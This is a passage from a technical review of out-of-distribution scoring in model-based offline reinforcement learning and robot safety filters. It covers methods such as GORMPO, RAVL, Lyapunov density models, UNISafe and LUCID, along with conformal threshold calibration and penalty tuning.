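A density-style score depends on the recordings, not the dynamics model, so it does not vanish when the model becomes perfect. It would then penalise correct predictions, but it could also keep the policy away from distant edge-of-reach states. GORMPO's penalty is probably too small for that, since it deducts at most 0.8 points per step and an untrained value has no upper limit. When added to plain MBPO, GORMPO did well on the running robot but failed on the hopping and walking robots, a pattern much like that in the true-simulator test. Tumay and colleagues blame the failures on accumulated model error and wrongly predicted falls, but untrained values are another possible cause.

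Truncation can make the problem worse by making rollouts stop in more places. IDI discards the step that crosses its threshold, but the last accepted step still bootstraps from the value of the state it reached. If every step the policy tries from that state is rejected, the rollouts never train its value. MoMo has the same difficulty. Its value target includes a penalty on unfamiliar actions, but the Morse network extrapolates poorly to unseen states.

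Cutting a rollout based on its OOD score should leave the last state close to the recorded data, where the value network has learned from similar states. Cutting after a fixed number of steps does not ensure this. Whether a density-based cut helps or hurts overall depends on how sharply values change near the edge of the data. Running MoMo and IDI with the true simulator would test this directly.

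When MC-ETM cuts off a rollout for high energy, it sets the future value to zero instead of bootstrapping. However, it still bootstraps when a rollout reaches the five-step limit with low energy. The disagreement penalty gives no protection there, because it applies the same value function to every model's prediction. If the models agree on the next state, the penalty is small even if the value function was never trained on that state.

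Sims and colleagues instead measure uncertainty in the values themselves. Their method, RAVL, trains an ensemble of value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest estimate in the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_i Q_i(s', \pi(s')).$$

At a well-trained state, the estimates might range from 98 to 102, so taking the minimum lowers the target only slightly. At an edge-of-reach state, they might range from 20 to 180, and the target uses 20. An extra training term keeps the value functions diverse, because the minimum of ten identical overestimates is still an overestimate. The table's values are averages over three datasets per robot.

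| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopping | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walking | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

RAVL uses neither an OOD score nor a penalty on dynamics disagreement, yet it averages 77.3 over all twelve datasets with learned models, less than four points behind MC-ETM and MoMo. A better detector of model error therefore has little room to improve scores on these benchmarks. Sims and colleagues attribute this to the high accuracy of the dynamics models on these tasks and expect both problems to matter elsewhere. On tasks with image observations, they kept a penalty on dynamics disagreement alongside RAVL because the penalty improved performance.

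## Scores that account for where a state leads

A penalty or cut based on a one-step OOD score depends on how well the data cover the current step, not on which steps can follow it. The robot may have no well-covered action available in a well-covered state, and a sparsely covered state may lead straight back to dense data.

Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction. One way leads down a ramp to a loading bay, and the ramp is too steep to climb back up. The operators often drove the robot down the ramp but usually stopped recording at the bottom, so the data contain little from the bay. The other way leads to the busy corridor through a side passage that the robot seldom used.

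| State and action | Energy | After one backup | After two backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, take the ramp | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Ramp, continue to the bay | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Bay, any action | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Junction, take the side passage | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Side passage, continue to the corridor | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Corridor, keep driving | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A planner that only rejects steps with energy above 7 would accept the ramp, whose two steps have energies of 1 and 2. The robot would then be stuck in the bay, where every action has energy 9. The energy along the side passage starts higher than on the ramp but never exceeds 6.

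Planning three steps ahead would reveal this trap, but Kang and colleagues show how to construct a longer one for any fixed horizon. In their example, a robot moves along a line of whole numbers. Each action is added to its position, and the reward equals the action, so moving right earns more reward. For a horizon of ten steps, half the data come from walks that go right from 0 to 10, one unit at a time, and then take one of 1,000 different actions at random. The other half come from walks that go left to −10 and stay there. Every action on the way has probability 1/22, or energy 3.1, while each action at 10 has probability 1/22,000, or energy 10.0.

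A ten-step plan that moves right from 0 passes a threshold of 7 because its last step starts at 9. The planner can detect the problem at 10 only after the first step, which is too late because between 1 and 9 the data contain only moves to the right.

### Lyapunov density models

Control engineers use Lyapunov functions to show that a system can stay near a resting point. Such a function gives each state a number that suitable actions can always keep from rising. Kang and colleagues apply the idea to data coverage. For deterministic dynamics that lead from $(s,a)$ to $s'$, and with $E(s,a) = -\log p(s,a)$, a Lyapunov density model (LDM) is a continuous function $G(s,a)$ that meets two conditions:

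1. For every state and action, there is a next action $a'$ with $G(s',a') \le G(s,a)$.
2. $G(s,a) \ge E(s,a)$ everywhere.

The guarantee follows from these two conditions. If $G(s_0,a_0) \le 7$, the first condition gives an action $a_1$ with $G(s_1,a_1) \le 7$, then an action $a_2$ with $G(s_2,a_2) \le 7$, and so on indefinitely. By the second condition, the energy never exceeds 7 along this path, so the density never falls below $e^{-7}$.

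A constant larger than every energy also meets both conditions, but it cannot tell one action from another. The least restrictive LDM is

$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\; \max_{t\ge 0}\; E(s_t,a_t),$$

the highest energy the system must pass through if it takes $a_0$ now and the best possible actions afterwards. To compute it, one starts from $G_0 = E$ and repeats the backup

$$G_{k+1}(s,a) = \max\Big\{E(s,a),\; \min_{a'} G_k(s',a')\Big\}.$$

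The table shows the result for the delivery robot. After one backup, the ramp still looks better than the side passage, with a value of 2 against 6, because the bay's energy has moved back by only one step. After the second backup, the ramp's value is 9, so a threshold of 7 excludes it.

Because the backup takes a maximum, $G$ does not depend on how long the energy stays high. The side passage would have a value of 6 even if the robot had to stay there forever.

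How much of the well-covered region remains usable depends on the policy that collected the data. Kang and colleagues computed exact LDMs for a system that spirals outwards unless a controller stabilises it. With data from random actions centred on zero, the system could stay within only a very small part of the densest region, whereas with data from a noisy stabilising controller it could stay within most of it.

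### Learning the function from the same data

To plan with an LDM, Kang and colleagues maximise predicted reward subject to $G(s_t,a_t) \le -\log c$ at every step, where $c$ is the lowest density they accept. The guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics, a correct density and a correct $G$. In practice, $G$ is a network trained on the same data as the dynamics model, so it can also be unreliable outside that data.

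For each recorded transition, training moves $G(s,a)$ towards $\max\{E(s,a),\, \gamma\, G(s',\pi(s'))\}$, where a second network $\pi$ learns to output the action with the lowest $G$. This minimisation is prone to the optimizer's curse. If $G$ is too low for an action not recorded in $s'$, $\pi$ will tend to choose it, and the error will spread backwards to the states that lead to $s'$. Kang and colleagues therefore add a term that raises $G$ for actions outside the data, and use the higher of two networks' estimates in the target. Their proof also replaces the learned value with $\max\{G, E\}$, which would give a high score to any action with high energy, but the planner in the experiments used the network's output alone.

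Their error bound shows how sensitive the result is. Let $\epsilon$ be the average regression error per backup and $R$ the largest factor by which the system can raise its density from any starting point. After many backups, the average error in $G$ is at most

$$\frac{R\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the ten-step trap, $R$ is 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a regression error of 0.001 can then, in the worst case, produce an average error of 10 in $G$, which is more than the 6.9 difference in energy between the trap and the states leading to it. A small training loss therefore does not guarantee that $G$ can identify the trap.

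The discount $\gamma$ also weakens the guarantee because it reduces the energies of distant states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loading bay's energy of 9 counts as 7.3 at the junction. If the ramp were one step longer, that energy would count as 6.6 and fall below the threshold. Kang and colleagues used no discount in two of their three tasks.

Those tasks were to move a simulated hopping robot to a target, land a spacecraft on a chosen pad and control a simulated patient's blood glucose. The datasets contained between one million and 8.5 million transitions. In each task, planning with the LDM earned more reward than planning with a density threshold, a threshold on ensemble disagreement or no constraint. This was true both at each method's best threshold and in total over a range of thresholds. The hopping robot fell over with a loose threshold, hopped to the target with a medium one and stood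 still with the strictest one.

Two details make the comparison less conclusive. All the planners looked only one step ahead, where a density threshold takes the least account of later states, so the results do not show how much of the LDM's advantage would remain with a horizon of ten or twenty steps. For the hopping robot and the spacecraft, Kang and colleagues also manually assigned a low density to states where an episode ended early, such as in a fall. The LDM learned from these labels, while the density threshold apparently used the unaltered density. Since they used the failure rate to measure how often the planner left the data, the labels gave the LDM some direct information about the outcome being measured.

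### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

The same kind of backup can protect a robot that plans from camera images. A safety filter checks each action that another controller proposes and replaces it if it would lead to a failure. Earlier filters for latent world models learned from labelled failures, such as a dropped block, and could not recognise failures missing from the data. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) also counts an unfamiliar prediction as a failure.

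Let $z$ be the latent state and $\ell(z)$ a learned margin that is negative when the state looks like a known failure. Let $u$ be the ensemble disagreement about the transition that led to $z$, and $\epsilon$ a threshold that held-out recordings rarely exceed. The combined margin is

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor. It is negative if the state is a known failure or the transition is unfamiliar. Reachability analysis then finds the states from which the robot can still avoid both. It computes the value

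$$V(z,u) = \min\Big\{\tilde\ell(z,u),\; \max_{a} V(z',u')\Big\},$$

which is the smallest margin on the best available path. If $V$ is negative, the robot cannot avoid failure in the model's imagination, whatever it does. This is an LDM with the sign reversed. If the margin at each step of the delivery robot's route is 7 minus the energy, the ramp has a value of −2 and the side passage +1.

The method, UNISafe, computes $V$ and a fallback policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. When the robot runs, the filter applies three rules:

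1. If disagreement about the proposed action is at most $\epsilon$ and the predicted next state has a value above a small margin, the robot executes the action.
2. Otherwise, it executes the fallback policy's action, provided that disagreement about that action is at most $\epsilon$.
3. If the fallback action exceeds the threshold too, the robot halts.

The score's input matters because a world model can predict a familiar state in an unfamiliar situation. In one test, a simulated car steered towards a region missing from the data. As the imagined car entered the region, the model abruptly moved it to a safe place, and the states it predicted after that looked ordinary. A score on the predicted state alone misses such a jump, but a score on the state and action can flag the step that caused it.

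Seo and colleagues compared several OOD measures on this car, for which they could compute the truly unsafe states. The ensemble measure subtracts the randomness each network predicts, so it responds mainly to missing data. The density estimates come from normalizing flows.

| OOD measure | Unsafe states rated safe | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 5% | 97% |
| Density of latent state and action | 12% | 77% |
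| Density of latent state | 44% | 64% |

The density misses more unsafe states than the first measure but makes fewer errors on safe ones, so the two are almost equally accurate, at 94% and 93%, when safe and unsafe states count equally. In the closed-loop test, however, one fatal mistake is enough to fail a drive, so the density's extra misses lower its score by 20 points.

In another version of the task, the car had to avoid an obstacle, and the data contained 1,000 expert drives and only 50 random ones. A filter that used only labelled failures rated 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starts, with the car facing the obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe 82% of the time and the older filter 63%. Over all starts, UNISafe did no better than the older filter, at 97% compared with 98%. In the car tasks, UNISafe also relied on the car's true position, which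 Seo and colleagues used to switch off the OOD penalty outside the mapped area, where the car was safe but the data had no coverage.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
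| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and low density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Known failures and total ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The density-based filter reduced failures but did worse than UNISafe. Seo and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of modelling likelihood in a high-dimensional latent space. Total variance, which also counts ordinary randomness, gave the fewest failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

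A physical robot arm played the block-stacking game Jenga after training on 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. When Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, UNISafe allowed fewer collapses than the filter for known failures.

The paper does not claim that the filter guarantees safety. The calibration limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions but doesn't limit how often it misses unfamiliar ones, and the value function is a learned approximation. The separate ensemble may also fail to reflect the world model's actual uncertainty.

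### Limiting an imagined adversary

UNISafe judges an action by its expected outcome, even when the action could have several outcomes. Tilting a spatula may slide a fried egg onto a plate or flip it over, depending on how much oil is underneath. A cautious robot should choose an action that works in either case, but a latent world model has no variable for the amount of oil that a planner could set to its worst value.

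Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, instead train an adversary that changes the model's predictions. Their method, LUCID, computes

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a\; \min_{q \in \mathcal{F}(z,a)}\; \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim q}\, V(z')\Big\},$$

where $q$ is a distribution over next latent states and $\mathcal{F}(z,a)$ is the set of distributions the adversary may choose from. The robot picks the action, and the adversary then picks the worst outcome in the set.

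Two constraints define the set. First, $q$ must stay close to the world model's prediction, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Held-out recordings determine the allowed distance, so that the set nearly always includes what really happens. Second, $q$ may only rarely produce states with a bad OOD score, which comes from a flow-based density estimator trained on the latent states of the recordings.

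The calibrated distance ensures only that the set is large enough to include real outcomes. In a latent space with a thousand dimensions, the set also includes many states that correspond to nothing physical, and an adversary that searches for harm will find them. It exploits the model to find false disasters, much as an ordinary planner does to find false successes. The OOD score removes many of these false disasters.

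The OOD score would not be enough by itself either. If the recordings contain failures, an egg on the floor is a familiar state, so the score would not prevent the adversary from moving the egg there from a level spatula. The limit on distance rules out this jump if the model assigns it a very low probability.

This division of labour also explains why LUCID can score the predicted state alone, which worked badly in the earlier car test. In the car test, the score had to detect that the model was predicting without data, but the predicted state looked normal. LUCID's score has to detect that the adversary has pushed a prediction away from anything in the recordings.

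Seo and Bajcsy tested the constraints on a simulated car whose position drifted unpredictably, again with the truly unsafe states known.

| Version | Safe states rated unsafe | Unsafe states rated safe |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0% | 34% |
| LUCID | 2% | 7% |
| No OOD constraint | 76% | 0% |
| Half the calibrated distance | 0% | 27% |
| Twice the calibrated distance | 73% | 1% |

Doubling the distance did nearly as much damage as removing the OOD constraint, so the OOD score cannot make up for a badly chosen distance.

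In a simulated task where a robot arm slid one block onto another with unknown mass and friction, LUCID raised one controller's success rate from 44% to 73% and cut its failure rate from 54% to 19%. Without the OOD constraint, the success rate was zero and the failure rate was 43%. Excessive pessimism did not make the robot safe. If every action appears to lead to failure, the filter has little basis for choosing the least dangerous one.

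Some of LUCID's safety comes from not finishing the task. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 physical settings each. LUCID cut failures from 47% to 11%, but the success rate rose only from 33% to 34% because most of the prevented failures became timeouts.

LUCID, used as a safety filter, reduced failures from 44% to 13% on a real robot arm serving fried eggs. Different tapes on the spatula changed its friction. In a second experiment, a learned policy proposed eight short action sequences and the world model chose among them. Using LUCID's pessimistic predictions to choose raised the success rate from 35% to 70%, but with only 20 trials per method, this was an increase from 7 successes to 14.

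The adversary can still violate either constraint, because training enforces both as penalties rather than strict limits. It cannot generate outcomes that the world model never learned to represent. The method needs a world model that outputs an explicit probability distribution, which excludes deterministic models and most video generators.

### Scores for observations and scores for imagined states

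Some detectors for world-model agents score only the latest observation. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues use one to protect an agent from faulty sensors in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. The world model predicts a distribution over the latent state before each observation, then computes a second distribution that takes the observation into account. Surprise is the KL divergence between the two. If the model predicts a mean speed of 2.0 m/s and both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.1, a reading that shifts the mean to 2.1 gives a surprise of 0.5, and one that shifts it to 3.0 gives 50.

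An agent with several sensors looks for the subset of readings with the least surprise and ignores the rest. An agent with one camera uses the image's reconstruction error instead. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent tries to remove the noise, and if that fails, it discards the image and continues from the model's prediction. In a driving simulator, these methods kept rewards higher than the alternatives did as sensors failed, although the tests with several sensors always left at least one intact.

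A planner cannot use surprise to rank imagined plans, because it has not yet observed the future states. Surprise can show that the last prediction was wrong, but only after the robot has acted.

The methods also respond differently to an alarm. UNISafe treats the model's prediction as unreliable and avoids the action, whereas Zollicoffer and colleagues treat the sensor reading as unreliable and rely on the prediction. Discarding the images is right when there is glare on the lens. But the images may be just as surprising when the delivery robot has entered a room it has never seen, and a high surprise score does not distinguish the two cases. Discarding the images in the new room would leave the robot relying on its model where the model has no data.

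A planner still needs to check its observations, since a filter for imagined states relies on the starting state being familiar. Seo and colleagues tested this in the Jenga task by changing the scene's appearance. When they changed only the colour of the target block, disagreement stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. When the scene looked very different from the training images, disagreement exceeded the threshold even for the fallback action, and the robot halted.

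## Setting the threshold and the penalty weight, and testing the score

A trained OOD score ranks inputs, but using it in a planner also requires a threshold, which defines which scores are too high, and a penalty weight, which sets how much predicted reward to give up to avoid them. Held-out recordings are enough to set the threshold. The penalty weight is harder to set because the best value depends on how much harm the model's errors do, which becomes clear only when plans run in the real environment.

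### A threshold from held-out scores

Tumay and colleagues compute the log-density of held-out transitions and set GORMPO's threshold at the 1st percentile, so about 1% of ordinary transitions are wrongly flagged. The scores should come from held-out data because a network often gives its training examples a higher density than new examples from the same source. Holding out whole episodes is safer than holding out single transitions because neighbouring transitions are nearly identical.

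As with IDI's cutoff, false alarms add up over a rollout. At a 1% false-alarm rate per step, 15 ordinary steps would raise at least one alarm with probability $1 - 0.99^{15} = 14\%$ if alarms were independent. Keeping the rate at 1% over all 15 steps would then require 0.07% per step, which is too rare to estimate from a few thousand transitions. An easier method is to cut the held-out episodes into 15-step pieces, record the worst score in each, and use the 99th percentile of those scores as the threshold. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, similarly bases its threshold on the largest deviation in each calibration episode.

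*SUMO* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) scores an imagined transition by its distance to the nearest recorded transitions. It cuts the rollout if that score exceeds the highest score in the dataset multiplied by an adjustable factor. With a million recordings, a new one from the same source would exceed the dataset's highest score about once in a million times. But one corrupted recording can raise the threshold so high that no rollout is cut.

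### Conformal calibration

A percentile from a small sample is itself uncertain. Conformal prediction corrects for this. With $N$ held-out scores and an allowed false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil .$$

For 100 held-out scores and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 96th smallest score. If a new score is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 101 scores is equally likely, it has a 96 in 101 chance of ranking 96th or lower. It therefore passes with probability 95.05%, whatever the distribution of the scores. With fewer than 19 held-out scores, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so no finite threshold can guarantee a pass probability of at least 95%.

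The 95% pass rate is an average over possible calibration sets. The true pass rate for any one threshold varies around it, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for 100 calibration scores and 0.7 for 1,000.

Steps within a trajectory depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable. In UNISafe, Seo and colleagues therefore treat a whole trajectory as one example. With 50 held-out trajectories, one could compute the 95th percentile of the scores within each and set the threshold to the 49th smallest of those 50 values. A new trajectory from the same source would then have at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps exceed the threshold.

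Even whole episodes may not be independent. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), who monitor planners for faulty actuators in *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?*, note that part of a world model's error stays constant over an episode or recording session. Their detector can mistake this error for a fault. Calibration data should therefore come from several sessions.

Conformal calibration limits only false alarms, so it doesn't show whether a score can detect unfamiliar inputs. A random score calibrated to flag 5% of familiar inputs would also flag only 5% of unfamiliar ones. The miss rate can also be very sensitive to the threshold. In Seo and colleagues' simulated car task, raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states rated safe from 5% to 57%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased the share of safe states rated unsafe from 7% to 15%.

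### When the planner chooses the inputs

A planner chooses its inputs using a model trained on similar recordings, so those inputs are not exchangeable with the recordings. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this feedback covariate shift, in which the choice of inputs depends on the training data but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

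The score is meant to flag unfamiliar plans, so more alarms on planned steps are not a problem in themselves. But the search favours steps that the model overrates, so even if 99% of the held-out steps below the threshold have small prediction errors, the percentage may be much lower for the planned steps below it.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how quickly such a guarantee can fail. Using a released latent world model and 192 transitions from a real robot arm, they calibrated a bound on the prediction error that should hold 90% of the time. They then kept the model and the robot's physics the same but more often sampled large arm movements, which the model predicts less accurately. As they strengthened this shift in three steps, the bound held for 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0% of transitions.

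The remedy is to weight each calibration example by how much more often the new controller produces it:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{rec}}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{rec}}(a\mid s)},$$

where $d$ is how often a controller visits a state and $\pi$ how often it chooses the action there. A classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones can estimate this ratio without seeing any outcomes. Under the strongest shift, weighting restored the coverage to 91%. But a few examples then carried most of the weight, so 500 calibration examples were worth only 73. Capping the weights at 5 raised that number to 125 and lowered the coverage to 84%.

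Weighting cannot help with states that the recordings never visit, which are the states an OOD score has to catch, because the denominator of the weighting ratio is zero there. Mittal and Gupta's guarantee also covers only one prediction step. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that weighting ratios are hard to evaluate in high dimensions, which has limited the use of these methods in practice. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) that conformal guarantees can in theory cover any data distribution, but the most general version is impractical to compute. As of November 2026, *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) still notes that standard conformal risk control does not directly apply to a policy that keeps learning from the data it collects.

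Another approach is to calibrate on whole planning problems. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) does this and uses the resulting threshold to tighten the constraints on new problems from the same distribution. If the calibration scores come from the planner's own plans, they include the effect of its search, but obtaining the true outcomes of those plans requires a simulator or real trials.

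### Choosing the penalty weight

A hard constraint needs no penalty weight. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) fits an ellipsoid around the latent features of its calibration recordings and sizes it by conformal prediction. The planner may use only plans whose predicted states, with a margin for model error, stay inside the ellipsoid at every step. It therefore rejects any plan that violates this constraint even slightly, however large the reward.

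With a penalty, a sensible starting weight makes the penalty vary about as much between candidates as the predicted reward does:

$$\lambda_0 = \frac{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}{\operatorname{std}(U_1,\dots,U_n)},$$

where $R_i$ is the predicted return of candidate $i$ and $U_i$ its total OOD score. In the earlier example, plans A, B and C had predicted rewards of 100, 130 and 180 and energies of 2, 10 and 70, which gives $\lambda_0 = 33.0/30.3 = 1.09$. A sweep in factors of about three around this value covers every possible choice. The planner picks C at 0.11 and 0.34, B at 1.09 and 3.4, and A at 11. The candidates should come from the first round of CEM, because those in later rounds are too similar, and the weight should stay fixed during the search so that the objective doesn't change.

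For policy training, Qiao and colleagues divide each OOD score by the largest one and multiply the result by the largest possible reward, so with a weight of 1, the penalty is at most that reward. One extreme score can then make all the other penalties tiny.

No default penalty weight works for every dataset. When Lu and colleagues tuned ensemble penalties separately for twelve D4RL datasets, the best weights ranged from 0.21 to 39, partly because the best type of penalty also differed. They also tuned the rollout length and the number of models for each dataset, and the average score was 65.2. With a single setting for all datasets and a rule that adjusted the weight automatically during training, the average was 49.0. This 16-point gap is much larger than the margins of about one point that separate the best published methods.

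### What tuning costs

A planner can change its penalty weight between decisions, whereas policy training must produce a new policy for each weight. In both cases, comparing the true returns under different weights requires trials in the real environment.

Tumay and colleagues tried six weights for GORMPO with one random seed and budgeted 100 episodes in the simulator. A Half-cheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps, so this amounts to 100,000 steps of real experience. Boney and colleagues' planner, which used an energy penalty, learned to run well from scratch in 20,000 steps. Extra trials are easy to run in a simulator, but offline learning is meant to avoid them on a physical robot or a patient.

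Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many papers on offline learning tune with an unstated number of trials, so their scores depend on the amount of tuning as well as the method. By their definitions, GORMPO does "pre-deployment policy selection" rather than purely offline learning. Jackson and colleagues propose training 20 policies with settings drawn from a fixed range, then repeatedly simulating a tuner that chooses among eight of them, one trial episode at a time. The published result is a curve of the chosen policy's true return against the number of trials.

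Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from the recordings alone. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that off-policy estimators either have variance that grows exponentially with the number of steps or need tuning themselves. Importance sampling, for example, divides each recorded action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that produced the recordings, then multiplies these ratios across all steps. If each ratio is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, the product averages 1, but after 100 steps its variance is about five billion. Tumay and colleagues rejected off-policy estimators because they are least reliable where data are sparse.

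*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its tuning method, TOReL, uses no trials in the environment, and a tuner with access to the environment needed many trials to match it. On a simulated walking robot, the online tuner never matched TOReL within its allotted trials. TOReL worked especially well with ReBRAC, a method without a dynamics model, so the result may not apply to density penalties.

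Without trials or a reliable estimator, one can still choose the smallest weight at which the planner's final plans pass the threshold about as often as recorded sequences do. This limits how far plans stray from the data, but it doesn't show whether straying would have been worthwhile.

### Tests of increasing relevance

The easiest test is to add noise to recorded trajectories and measure how well the score separates the noisy copies from the originals. Tumay and colleagues take five random trajectories and add Gaussian noise with a non-zero mean to every observation and action. A shift of 0.5 in each of Half-cheetah's 23 numbers moves a transition by $0.5\sqrt{23} = 2.4$, always in the same direction. Passing this test is weak evidence that a score will detect a planner's bad transitions, which can lie in any direction and may keep each number within its normal range. A poor result can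 also be misleading. Tumay and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model did badly partly because such models are trained to remove Gaussian noise.

A more relevant test is the rank correlation between the score and the true prediction error on data from other controllers, which is 1 if the score orders the errors perfectly and 0 if the two are unrelated. The test needs only recordings from several controllers, not a simulator. In Lu and colleagues' version, ensemble disagreement reached about 0.8, while two other published ensemble measures reached only 0.03 to 0.36. The linear correlation was lower even for disagreement, at 0.64 and 0.56. The lower linear correlation matters for a penalty, which subtracts the score's value, but not for a threshold, which uses only the ranking.

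The same correlation is more informative when measured on states that the planner or policy proposes. Lu and colleagues took such states from the five unpenalised policies whose returns the model overestimated most, and the ensemble's correlation on these states dropped for the running robot. This test needs a simulator that can start from any state. On a physical robot, one can only execute plans and compare the predictions with what happens. The search can exploit errors in the score too, so the test should also include plans found with the penalty switched on. One way to do this is to execute the current plan after each search iteration.

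AUROC can overstate a detector's usefulness when bad steps are rare. In the replayed rollouts, ensemble disagreement identified the worst 1% of errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but its average precision, which reflects how many alarms are correct, was only 0.25. If a detector catches 90% of such errors and flags 5% of the other steps, only 15% of its alarms are correct.

The final test compares the planner's true return under the OOD penalty with its return under no penalty and under an ensemble penalty, using the same tuning budget. A constant penalty on every imagined step is another useful control. If it achieves as high a return as the OOD penalty, the score's ranking of states adds nothing.

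### GORMPO's detection results

GORMPO's experiments include the noise test and measure the final return, but they omit the two tests in between. Tumay and colleagues say it is not trivial to run a controlled detection test on the dynamics model's own rollouts. They compared five density estimators: KDE, a VAE, a coupling flow, a diffusion model and a continuous flow.

One dataset comes from 379 patients with a heart pump, and the task is to lower the pump's support level while keeping the patient stable. Each input has 73 numbers describing an hour of measurements and the pump level. The other three datasets are D4RL recordings of simulated running, hopping and walking robots, from which the researchers removed between 22% and 27.5% of the samples to create a sparse region.

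The continuous flow was the best detector on the heart-pump data. On the robot data, the VAE was best for Half-cheetah, the coupling flow was best for Hopper and Walker2d, and the diffusion model had the lowest AUROC.

A score that ranked transitions well could still have a poor threshold. On the robot data, KDE had a high AUROC, but its threshold was so poorly placed that its accuracy was close to guessing. The continuous flow's threshold was the 1st percentile of held-out scores, so it should have falsely flagged about 1% of the unaltered recorded transitions, but it flagged about half. Five trajectories may be too few to represent the dataset, or the flow's scores may differ greatly between episodes.

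### GORMPO's returns

On the heart-pump data, the policy trained with the continuous flow earned the highest reward of the GORMPO versions and made the fewest abrupt pump changes. The coupling flow gave the best weaning score of any method tested, but no method was best on all three measures. The VAE and diffusion penalties stayed at zero throughout training, so they could not discourage unsafe actions. These results come from a learned patient simulator that was also used to tune the penalty weight, so a policy that exploits the simulator's errors would look good in both tuning and the final evaluation.

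In the robot experiments, the researchers added each density penalty to plain MBPO and to MOBILE, which already penalises ensemble disagreement. The table gives the average D4RL score and standard deviation over three seeds for the four neural estimators.

| Robot and base method | No density penalty | VAE | Coupling flow | Diffusion | Continuous flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, MBPO | 63.7 ± 8.2 | 89.9 ± 1.5 | 86.0 ± 8.3 | 85.7 ± 4.2 | 80.3 ± 13.7 |
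| Half-cheetah, MOBILE | 104.0 ± 1.6 | 106.0 ± 0.5 | 104.6 ± 1.2 | 103.0 ± 1.4 | 104.8 ± 0.4 |
| Hopper, MBPO | 4.8 ± 3.2 | 2.3 ± 0.7 | 10.0 ± 9.0 | 14.1 ± 8.7 | 5.1 ± 3.9 |
| Hopper, MOBILE | 95.2 ± 24.5 | 113.0 ± 0.5 | 95.5 ± 29.8 | 113.0 ± 0.6 | 112.9 ± 0.6 |
| Walker2d, MBPO | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 8.2 ± 6.0 | 10.1 ± 5.3 | 5.2 ± 0.5 | 3.4 ± 2.2 |
| Walker2d, MOBILE | 116.0 ± 2.4 | 117.0 ± 4.3 | 118.0 ± 2.7 | 117.0 ± 4.5 | 49.2 ± 40.7 |

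The clearest gain is on Half-cheetah with MBPO, where every estimator in the table helped and the VAE raised the score by 41%. But MOBILE scored higher still without a density penalty, and adding one changed its score by at most two points.

The gain on Hopper, from 95 to 113, could be due to chance. Two runs near 113 and one near 60 would produce roughly the averages and spreads in the 95-point results, including KDE's 95.2 ± 30.0. In that case, three of the 18 Hopper runs with MOBILE failed, one each without a density penalty, with KDE and with the coupling flow. If one run in six fails whatever the penalty, 58% of three-run averages would contain no failure, so three seeds are too few to show whether the density penalties prevented failures.

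On Walker2d, adding the continuous flow penalty lowered MOBILE's performance score from 116 to 49, so an out-of-distribution score can make a method that already works much worse. Tumay and colleagues link the large spread between runs to fluctuations in the penalty during training and to the difficulty of predicting when the walking robot falls.

They also tested three of the estimators with MOBILE on medium-quality D4RL datasets, where the density penalties did not improve the average score. Averaged over the three robots, MOBILE scored 89.8 without a density penalty (as reported in its own paper), 89.6 with the VAE, 88.7 with the coupling flow and 86.0 with the diffusion model.

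### Why the best detector on Hopper did not give the best policy

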